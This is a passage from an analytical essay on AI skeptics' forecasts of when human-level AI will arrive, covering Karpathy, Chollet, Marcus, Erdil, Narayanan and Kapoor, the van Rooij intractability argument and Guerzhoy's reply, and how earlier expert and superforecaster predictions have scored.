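Karpathy also wants researchers to find a "cognitive core", a model that keeps its problem-solving strategies but has lost much of its memorized knowledge. He suspects that having so much knowledge makes models rely too heavily on what is already on the internet.

Unlike Sutton, he doesn't want to start again without LLMs. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages. It failed because an untrained network pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward. He said such agents now work better because developers build them on language models. He also doubts that a single learning algorithm could start from nothing and learn everything, as Sutton hopes. A newborn zebra runs within minutes, so evolution must have given it a great deal in advance. He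 regards training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

The interview took place before the 2026 models came out, so he was not responding to them. He already used two coding agents, Claude and Codex, every day and called them extremely impressive.

### François Chollet and learning new skills

Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of tests that measure whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules from very little evidence. According to Summify's automatic summary of a 2026 appearance, he predicts AGI by 2030, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of his test. This is the earliest date of the five, but also one of the least well documented. The summary includes no probability, and its wording may be firmer than his.

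Chollet's idea of general intelligence concerns learning, so a list of jobs a machine can do wouldn't settle whether it is AGI. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wants to measure the ability to infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and acquire new skills as efficiently as humans do. A machine could have those abilities in 2030 and still need years of practice before it could replace surgeons or lawyers. It might also cost too much to count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' surveys. His date of 2030 is therefore not directly comparable with the dates in those surveys.

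Chollet holds that pretraining, the stage in which developers train a model on vast amounts of text, has stopped improving "true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* explains his underlying complaint that the success of ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorizing many skills and being intelligent enough to acquire a new one.

Chollet's lab, Ndea, is working on program synthesis, in which a system solves a problem by writing a short program for it. Suppose a puzzle shows three colored patterns, each beside an altered version, and the system must alter a fourth pattern in the same way. The system has a library of simple operations, such as "mirror the pattern" and "turn red into blue", and has learned which combinations are promising. It finds that mirroring and then recoloring explains all three examples, so it does both to the fourth pattern.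 It can then add the combination to its library and use it as a single step in harder puzzles. The Decoder describes the aim as a system that meets new challenges with minimal extra training.

The missing invention is a way to make this search efficient enough for open-ended problems. According to Summify, Chollet believes true AGI could be a program of under 10,000 lines.

AI agents that write software have improved greatly in 2026, which Chollet attributes to how they are trained. Programs can be run and tested, so developers can let a model make huge numbers of attempts and reward those that pass. An agent trained this way can also learn to predict what code will do when it runs. Neither passing tests nor predicting what code will do shows that the model would be better at a task unlike anything in its training, especially one that can't be checked automatically. The argument would be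 weaker if agents improved just as quickly at work that computers can't grade.

### Gary Marcus and symbolic reasoning

Marcus's date is the hardest to establish. He expects AGI to come but "just not soon", and third parties have assigned conflicting dates to his view. Longterm Wiki's *Gary Marcus* lists his 2023 estimate as "2050+", with medium confidence. A chart in JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* puts his estimate at 2040 to 2075. Neither cites a statement by Marcus, so it would be unsafe to treat either as his forecast or derive a ten-year probability from it.

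He thinks LLMs can't reason reliably with symbols, meaning explicit rules and facts that a system can apply to any case. A calculator multiplies any two numbers by the same rules, whereas a neural network trained only on examples may fail on unusual cases. He favors hybrid systems, known as neurosymbolic AI, that add symbolic methods to neural networks, but no one has yet found a general way to combine the two.

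He has cited Sutton and Karpathy as allies. The blog dailyplanet quotes him concluding that AGI is not imminent and that "LLMs are not the royal road to getting there". Sutton and Karpathy support him on LLMs, but one of them gives even odds of AGI by 2040, which is weak support for expecting a long wait.

In April 2026, Marcus called the coding agent Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to *Gary Marcus*, an admiring profile from YesPress that also quotes him saying that "AGI is nowhere close". The two statements are compatible, because a coding agent pairs an LLM with ordinary software, such as compilers and tests, which is at least a step toward the hybrid systems he recommends. He has also bet money on his doubts, including a bet with the AI policy researcher Brundage at 10-to-1 odds.

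### The statements side by side

| Critic | Date | Claim | What is to arrive | Condition | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | About 2015 | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never | Designed beings as intelligent as people | None | Probabilities |
| Sutton | March 2025 | One in four by 2030, 50/50 by 2040 | Human-like intelligence | Computing keeps getting cheaper | Probabilities |
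| Sutton | July 2026 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Deep understanding of intelligence | None given | Probabilities, in a Chinese report |
| Sutton | July 2026 | 5, 10 or even 20 years | AGI | OaK can't be built yet | Range |
| LeCun | October 2024 | "A decade or so" (TechCrunch's words) | Human-level AI | Researchers pursue world models | Approximate date |
| LeCun | Before leaving Meta | "Several years if not a decade", with a long tail | Human-level AI | None given | Range with no upper limit |
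| LeCun | April 2026 | At best "on a good path" within five years | Human intelligence | A new approach | Remark excluding early arrival |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues" | An agent that can work like an employee or intern | Several known defects repaired | Remark |
| Chollet | 2026 | By 2030 (Summify's words) | AGI, judged by efficient learning of new skills | None given | Predicted year |
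| Marcus | Undated | "Just not soon" | AGI | New ideas, probably hybrid systems | Remark without a date |

### Two readings of "a decade away"

Karpathy did not give a probability for human-level AI within ten years. If his estimate of a decade is a median, it implies a 50 percent chance, but it could also be the date by which he sees only a 10 percent chance, which is one way to read Roytburg's "at least a decade".

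Other readings are possible. Karpathy spoke of averaging, so he might have meant the average of the waits he considers possible. With a constant yearly chance and an average wait of ten years, the chance of arrival within ten years is

$$1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63.$$

This is above 50 percent because a few very long waits raise the average. If the yearly chance rises over time, the result is $1-e^{-\pi/4}$, or about 54 percent. He might instead have meant the single most likely year.

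| Meaning of "a decade" | Constant yearly chance | Rising yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-percent date | 10% | 10% |
| Most likely year | — | 39% |
| Median date | 50% | 50% |
| Average wait | 63% | 54% |

(With a constant yearly chance, the first year is always the most likely one, so the second reading is impossible.)

Karpathy was describing a central expectation, which favors the figures between 39 and 63 percent over the 10 percent figure. But he was giving an intuition in conversation and may not have had a probability curve in mind. Toby Ord observes in his essay for Forethought that academics who name a year may hope people take it as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

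Applying one reading to every forecast is risky, as LeCun's statements show. If his "decade or so" of October 2024 was a median, he gave even odds of human-level AI by October 2034. In April 2026 he all but excluded its arrival before April 2031. For both to hold, nearly all of the 50 percent would have to fall in the last three and a half years, a chance of about 18 percent a year after almost none before. LeCun stresses the long tail of his forecast, so he is unlikely to believe that. Either he never meant the decade as a median, or he now expects human-level AI later than he did.

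### From "this will not work" to "it is far off"

It is tempting to conclude from the failings of LLMs that human-level AI must be distant. The conclusion needs a second premise, that no other method will succeed soon. Let $q$ be the probability that current methods are enough. Let $a$ be the chance of human-level AI within ten years if they are, and $b$ the chance if they aren't. The overall chance is then

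$$P=q\,a+(1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose an enthusiast puts $q$, the chance that current methods are enough, at 50 percent and $a$ at 60 percent. She has little faith in the alternatives, so she puts $b$ at 5 percent. Her total chance of human-level AI by 2036 is about 33 percent. Someone with Sutton's opinions might put $q$ at zero, which would make his forecast equal to $b$. With Sutton's implied 37 percent, his forecast would be higher than hers.

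Some critics infer from the limits of large language models that human-level AI is unlikely soon. The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. LeCun, Chollet and Sutton reject this inference because they expect another method to work, and all three lead or have founded organizations to develop one. Investors have given LeCun's AMI Labs more than $1 billion. Sutton and two colleagues have also written a 12-stage research plan, the Alberta Plan.

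Karpathy has a more general reason to expect new methods. He told Patel that he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in about 15 years, and that such shifts come "with almost surprising regularity". If they arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is between

$$1-e^{-10\times 2/15}\approx 0.74\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-e^{-10\times 3/15}\approx 0.86.$$

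The calculation is a reason to expect AI research to look different in 2036. It doesn't show that the next shift will supply what human-level AI needs, since each earlier shift left out something important.

Having several proposals also raises the chance that one will succeed. If four independent research programs each had a 10 percent chance of reaching human-level AI in ten years, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1-0.9^4$, or about 34 percent, even though a critic could say that each program will probably fail. In practice the programs aren't independent. World models, program synthesis and agents that learn from experience may all fail for the same reason, for example because nobody knows how to discover useful abstractions automatically. The chance would then be lower than 34 percent.

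Founders of companies developing new methods have reasons to say those methods will work soon, so it is fair to discount some of their optimism. There is less reason to discount Sutton's median, because he was already giving 2040 about a decade before he founded Oak Lab.

### How wide the error bars should be

A date that depends on something nobody has invented could be wrong by decades. *The Bitter Return*, a commentary by thesynthesisai, makes this point against Sutton. It grants that he is probably right in the long run about learning from experience, but notes that he admits his architecture has an obstacle with no known solution, while tools that give existing LLMs external memory are available now.

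The critics' own histories support the warning. LeCun spent at least ten years trying to train systems to predict video, hoping they would learn how the world works. He told Manyika he was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, while video proved much harder. He also said that a published idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. In old slides, Sutton named a "key technical problem" in how agents learn from experience, and about a decade later he still can't build the agent he wants.

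Forecasts of this kind can also be too late. Sutton's slides include a chart of steady progress in programs that played the board game Go, and its trend pointed to a computer world champion in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The trend was a poor guide because it didn't account for a better method, which combined the search that earlier programs used with neural networks that improved through games against themselves.

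Being very uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive doesn't necessarily mean giving it a low chance of arriving soon. Suppose it needs one invention followed by five years of engineering, so that it arrives within ten years only if the invention comes in the first five. One forecaster is sure that the yearly chance of the invention is 7 percent. A second is unsure how hard the problem is and considers yearly chances of 14 percent and 2 percent equally likely. The first forecaster's probability of human-level AI within ten years is about 30 percent, and the second's is about 31 percent.

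| | Sure of 7% a year | Split between 14% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 30% | 31% |
| Median wait | 15 years | 16 years |
| Wait with a 90% chance of being over | 37 years | 85 years |

The second forecaster's uncertainty more than doubles the longest wait she takes seriously but barely changes her probability of human-level AI within ten years. To lower that probability, she would need a reason to think the harder case is more likely. LeCun gives one when he says that for 70 years AI has proved harder than researchers expected. If this persuades her to give the easier case only a 20 percent chance, her ten-year probability falls from 31 to 18 percent.

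## Skeptics who expect a long wait, give very low figures or give none

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. He is often cited as an example of someone with a long timeline because of that estimate, but he also gave full automation about a 30 percent chance of arriving within ten years. That is roughly twice the chance of AGI by 2036 that the median LEAP expert's answers imply.

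Other skeptics think human-level AI is much less likely to arrive soon. A few put the chance below 1 percent, and one group of researchers claims to have proved that machine learning can't produce it in any realistic amount of time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that a date for AGI would mean much.

### Erdil's argument for 2045

Erdil's main evidence is revenue. He estimates that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do at home, and he assumes that AI that could automate all of it would earn about as much. He uses the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, to measure progress toward that sum.

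If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Since early 2023, however, its annualized revenue had grown by a fairly steady amount, about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil thinks that estimate is far too pessimistic and picks a curve between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles.

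If revenue has to double seven times, from about $160 billion to $20 trillion, and the first doubling takes a year, then on Erdil's assumption the second takes 1.4 years, the seventh takes 8.5, and all seven take 26. He writes that the exact percentage matters for the date, but that any slowdown would put full automation decades away. That seems too strong, because the seven doublings would take only 12 years if the growth rate fell by 15 percent per doubling.

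He cites the internet as a precedent for a slowdown. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Erdil doubts that AI will prevent a slowdown by taking over AI research and improving its own software, as many people with shorter timelines expect. His reasons are that a researcher's job involves much more than writing code and that discovering new methods takes large experiments. He gives about a 10 percent chance that, within ten years, software progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He calls his arguments against such a speed-up "not very strong" and says that if they fail, the speed-up is about as likely as not. If the speed-up requires them to fail, these two figures imply about an 80 percent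 chance that his arguments are right, which is high for arguments he considers weak.

Erdil also expects AI workers to need a lot of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at research tasks with many steps. He expects the advantage to shrink further on the jobs that are hardest to automate. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-center chips together had the computing power of about 4 million human brains, if his rough figure for one brain is right. If prices keep falling for another 20 years and spending is $10 trillion a year, the total would reach about ten times the power of all human brains. He considers that 20-year timeline a reasonable default for when AI's work becomes more important to the economy than people's.

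It is still unclear, even with the models of 2026, whether messy jobs are as hard to automate as he thinks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, the host looks at experiments in which AI managers ran a real cafe and a real shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The host considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

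### The early part of his forecast

If the yearly chance is constant and the median is 20 years, the chance within ten years is 29 percent, close to Erdil's stated 30 percent. The same assumptions give a 16 percent chance within five years and put the ten-percent date in 2028. Erdil would probably reject both figures, since he sees no trend that leads to full automation within a few years, and so would put more of his 30 percent in the early 2030s than the formula does.

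Full automation of remote work excludes physical jobs, but it requires AI to do every desk job. Because Erdil dates it by revenue, businesses would also have to be paying for the AI. Human-level AI in the loose sense could therefore come earlier.

Erdil used to expect a longer wait. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, his median for AI able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. If the chance is the same each year, a 40-year median implies about 16 percent within ten years, so his near-term probability roughly doubled in two years. The later question was also slightly harder, covering all remote work instead of 99 percent of remote jobs, so his views may have changed more than the forecasts show.

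Even his new median is long only by recent standards. In his Forethought essay, Ord recalls Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI arriving in the next 30 years. Erdil says that most people in the world would find his own forecast aggressive, and that economists such as William Nordhaus still think AGI may be more than a century away.

### AI as a normal technology

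Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have enormous effects. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

In a later essay, which the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes, they call treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided". They argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold and that crossing it wouldn't make clear what to do. They also object to basing policy on probabilities of this kind. Anyone who holds these views has little reason to publish a date for AGI.

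Narayanan does give a timescale for AI's transformative effects. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, he writes that they will unfold "over decades," because a better method changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganize their work around those products.

A long wait for these effects doesn't imply a long wait for human-level AI, unless developers need to deploy systems in the real world to build it. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the assumptions behind the essay, raises this possibility. If a system can learn a job only by working alongside real customers and colleagues, slow adoption will also slow the growth of its abilities.

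Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to a dated forecast in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), written with members of the *AI 2027* team. The two groups expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, because of rare and unusual errors. This forecast assumes that strong AGI hasn't yet emerged, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely AGI is. The *AI 2027* side can hardly mean it unconditionally, since Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 27 percent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028.

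The two Princeton researchers may not be skeptical about human-level AI in the long run. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan's comments to mean that today's systems will gradually develop into AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades. That interpretation is compatible with either a 2 percent or a 20 percent probability of AGI within ten years.

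In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every year since. He predicted that by 2050 there would still be no robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does. He attached no probability, so the prediction can't be converted into one for 2036. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued that researchers too readily treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. Her argument is a reason to distrust early dates, but it doesn't imply a specific later date.

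### How a forecast gets below 1 percent

Two essays give probabilities far below those of the panels and surveys. One puts transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 1 percent, and the other puts AGI by the end of 2032 at perhaps less than 1 in 10,000.

The 2043 estimate is the product of the chances of ten requirements, among them cheap robots, enough chips and no major war to interrupt the work. Multiplication makes such estimates fall quickly. If each of ten steps has a 60 percent chance, the chance of all ten is

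$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6 percent, although every step taken alone is more likely than not.

The product is reliable only if the other steps remain hard after one succeeds. If five of the ten steps follow almost automatically from the other five, the chance rises to $0.6^5$, or about 8 percent. Human-level AI in the loose sense doesn't require cheap robots, so dropping that requirement should also raise the estimate.

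### A claimed proof of intractability

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that any system built in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the mind is a kind of computer, so a machine could in principle do what a mind does. But they claim that finding the right program by learning from examples of human behavior would take impossibly long.

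They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and give her every advantage. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behavior as she likes and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation $s$ with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program $A$, no larger than her computer can store, that picks human-like behavior slightly more often than random guessing would:

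$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ge\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

$B$ is the set of all possible behaviors and $B_s$ is the set a person might show in situation $s$, so the fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The number $n$ is the length of a situation's description. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Her method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

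The proof depends on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to people. A solver receives strings of $n$ zeros and ones, each with a label that is also zero or one. The solver knows that one of two things is true:

- A short, fast program exists that predicts every label correctly.
- No short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

The solver has to decide which of two very different cases holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no method can do this in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A fixed power can be far smaller than an exponential even for short strings. When $n$ is 100, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is more than a million trillion trillion. The puzzle is hard because a rule can be easy to apply and still leave no visible pattern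 in the examples, as a good cipher does.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the puzzle's strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, run it several times, and test the best program on fresh examples. The perfect rule would have to exist if that program beat a coin toss, and almost certainly wouldn't exist if it didn't. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

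Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on how hard the real task is, since real engineers have worse data and want much better performance. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the parts would be a fast way to make the whole. In their view, today's systems seem human-like only because people don't test them critically enough.

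### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that a claimed proof of this impossibility changes its assumption about where the examples come from. They come from human behavior at first, but in the formal proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, because the labels can follow almost any rule. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such rule, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behavior is one of the rules no method can learn.

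He illustrates the problem by applying the same mathematics, which contains nothing specific to people, to other tasks. It would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, or to separate bright pictures from dark ones.

A class of problems can be intractable even if some cases are easy. Drawing up timetables, for example, is very hard in general but easy for a school with three teachers. Human behavior is highly structured, since people mostly produce grammatical sentences and legal chess moves. A learning method that suits this structure could succeed where a blind search would fail. Some neural networks do this with images, because their design suits how images are built up.

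Guerzhoy considers two ways to rescue the proof. First, van Rooij has stressed that it allows only sources a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that these still include strings of nonsense that no person would produce. Second, someone could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ciphers, so some human behavior must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the examples include their working, the learner's task becomes easier. A program could never predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret, random key, but few people would count that against its intelligence.

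His objection seems to rule out using the theorem as evidence about timing. He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to behave like people, and he thinks there are fundamental barriers to proofs of this kind. Even a repaired proof might have little bearing on human-level AI, because most definitions require a machine to do good work, not to behave as a person would. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without imitating how people play.

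Someone who gives human-level AI a 14 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and then decides there is a 1 in 20 chance that a repaired proof would rule it out, should lower the estimate only to about 13 percent.

### The AAAI survey asked about scaling, not dates

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) released a report on where the field is heading, written by a panel of 24 researchers, including Brooks. The panel disagreed with van Rooij about what is feasible, writing in its chapter on robots and other AI with bodies that there is so far no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance. The panel also surveyed the association's wider community, and 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder's headline about researchers who doubt that language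 models will achieve AGI was based on this survey.

The survey's 475 respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 percent answered those on embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent represents about 110 to 200 people. About two-thirds of all respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent worked in corporate research, so the survey mostly reflects the views of people outside the companies that build the largest models.

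Respondents didn't have to say when AGI would arrive, or whether another approach would produce it sooner. Sutton and LeCun could both have answered "very unlikely", as could someone who expects AGI in 2150 or never. Many respondents probably had an alternative in mind. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 percent thought symbolic methods, of the kind Marcus recommends, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* goes beyond what the question covered, since a researcher can think that scaling is insufficient and still expect it to be part of the solution.

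Experts were much more evenly divided in another survey that specified a date. In fall 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center, in *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, asked 231 experts and analysts whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI exists. Forty-nine percent called this unlikely, 45 percent called it likely, and the rest didn't know. The two surveys reached different people, and a scientific consensus could come years after AGI itself. Still, the comparison is a reason not to read the 76 percent as a forecast of a long wait.

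### Who is willing to name a year

Skeptics who publish dates may not be typical of skeptics. For *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch looked for people who had made at least two precise forecasts under similar definitions. Its chart shows 13 people, including Erdil and several prominent advocates of short timelines. FutureSearch says most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, but that trend excludes the many researchers who never gave a date.

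The AAAI panel suggests one reason for this silence. AI has gone through several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers promised too much. Academic researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the task. People who think AGI is a century away also have less practical reason to work out when it will come than people who think it is near.

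Suppose there are 100 skeptics. Forty of them privately give human-level AI a 25 percent chance within ten years, and sixty give it 3 percent. Half of the first group publish a figure, but only a tenth of the second group do.

| | All 100 skeptics | The 26 who publish |
|---|---|---|
| Give 25% | 40 | 20 |
| Give 3% | 60 | 6 |
| Mean | 12% | 20% |
| Median | 3% | 25% |

Most skeptics give a 3 percent chance, but the published figures alone would suggest that the typical skeptic gives 25 percent. Surveys reduce this bias by including people who would never write an essay about timelines, which is how the many researchers who answered zero were found.

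Selection can also make the published figures too low. A writer who wants to dampen enthusiasm for AGI may prefer a striking number, and 1 in 10,000 is more striking than 8 percent. As the reading of Narayanan's comments suggests, skeptics who give no figure don't necessarily put the probability at zero. The published figures of named critics are probably still too high to represent skeptics in general, but nobody has measured by how much.

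## How skeptical forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI for the 2030s, but many of the forecasters also answered shorter-range questions, and some of those outcomes are now known. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and exam questions. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the overall pace, though they expected at least one feat in mathematics to take decades longer than it apparently did. Whether these errors are evidence that human-level AI will come early depends on how closely test scores track progress toward it, and many skeptics think the link is weak.

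### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had known outcomes. (The total exceeds the 59 questions mentioned earlier, presumably because many of those had several parts or deadlines.) The 38 covered nuclear and biological weapons, clean energy, carbon capture and AI.

Four of the AI outcomes surprised both groups. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the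 probability each group had assigned to each outcome. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | — |

The ratio shows how far each outcome should move an observer toward the experts. If she began with equal trust in the two groups' pictures of AI, the Olympiad result alone should leave her favoring the experts by about 3.7 to 1, or 79 percent to 21. The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models probably lay behind all of them, and a forecaster who didn't expect it would have missed all four. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. Its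 actual strength is somewhere between that of one question and that of four independent ones.

Experts can have a high ratio and still forecast badly. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6 percent scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores 0.95.

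On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less technical progress than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

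This helps explain how the two groups could be about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the first rule but not the second. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for such questions but very poorly for AI test scores. A forecaster's overall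 accuracy in the tournament is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust her on AI.

The correlations between participants' scores on the 38 short-run questions and the risks they saw by 2100 were all close to zero, which gives no support to the idea that more accurate forecasters were either more or less worried. The comparison concerned catastrophes, not the arrival of AGI, and 38 questions may be too few to reveal a modest relationship. The next questions come due in 2030, including the one about whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists.

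### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Forecasts from the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) can be checked over a longer period. In 2016, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year, even if the lab chose not to.

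Levermore (2023) checked the list of tasks six and a half years after the survey. To allow for that extra year, he used what the researchers had expected within five and a half years. He judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Sorting his table by the probability they gave each task shows that they were also fairly well calibrated.

| Chance given within 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved |
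|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore calculated that the score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task one and a half times sooner. So neither a more skeptical survey nor a more optimistic one would have done better over this period.

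The score is less impressive than it looks. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28 percent chance, which also adds up to nine successes, would have scored 0.22. On this measure, the researchers knew roughly how many tasks AI would be able to do, but not much about which ones. Levermore's method partly explains this, because he rounded probabilities down. If a task had a 10 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he gave it a 10 percent chance at five and a half years.

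The result also depends on some close calls. According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a forum copy of his analysis, he had already changed his mind about two tasks, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. In a comment under another copy, he wrote that GPT-4 probably met the criteria for a task he had marked as not achieved, apparently writing a good high-school history essay. Counting it as achieved would move the score to 0.24, almost no better than saying 50 percent every time.

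AI progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. They had given even odds that AI would fold laundry as well as a shop employee within five and a half years, and that it would play the video game StarCraft at an expert level, seeing only the screen, within five. Levermore found that neither had happened. Later respondents seem to have agreed that the first survey's forecasts were often too optimistic. Grace and colleagues report that the predicted dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016.

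The 2016 forecasts look worst in mathematics. One of the 32 tasks was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, an extremely hard math exam for undergraduates in North America. The median researcher gave this a 10 percent chance of happening by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2051. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) says that the company's program solved all 12 problems on the December 2025 exam, writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

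Whether this meets the description depends on whether the time limit counts. Axiom finished only eight of its twelve proofs within the time allowed. At ten points per problem, those eight would have earned at most 80 points, while all twelve would have earned 120. The best human score was 110, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. Even on a strict reading, the date of 2051 given in 2016 was much too late.

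The researchers themselves had largely corrected it before the exam. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave AI at least an even chance of managing 33 of 39 tasks within ten years, including the Putnam competition. Two of the other six tasks involved original research: routinely producing theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and solving a long-standing open problem. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it did either.

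That ordering already looks doubtful. Scientific American describes a test in which the best AI system, which could consult several rival LLMs when it got stuck, solved six or seven of ten hard problems. Some of the wrong answers cost almost $1,000 each, and a mathematician complained that the systems left out so many citations that a human author might be accused of plagiarism. The survey's task is harder in one respect, because the machine must also come up with theorems worth proving.

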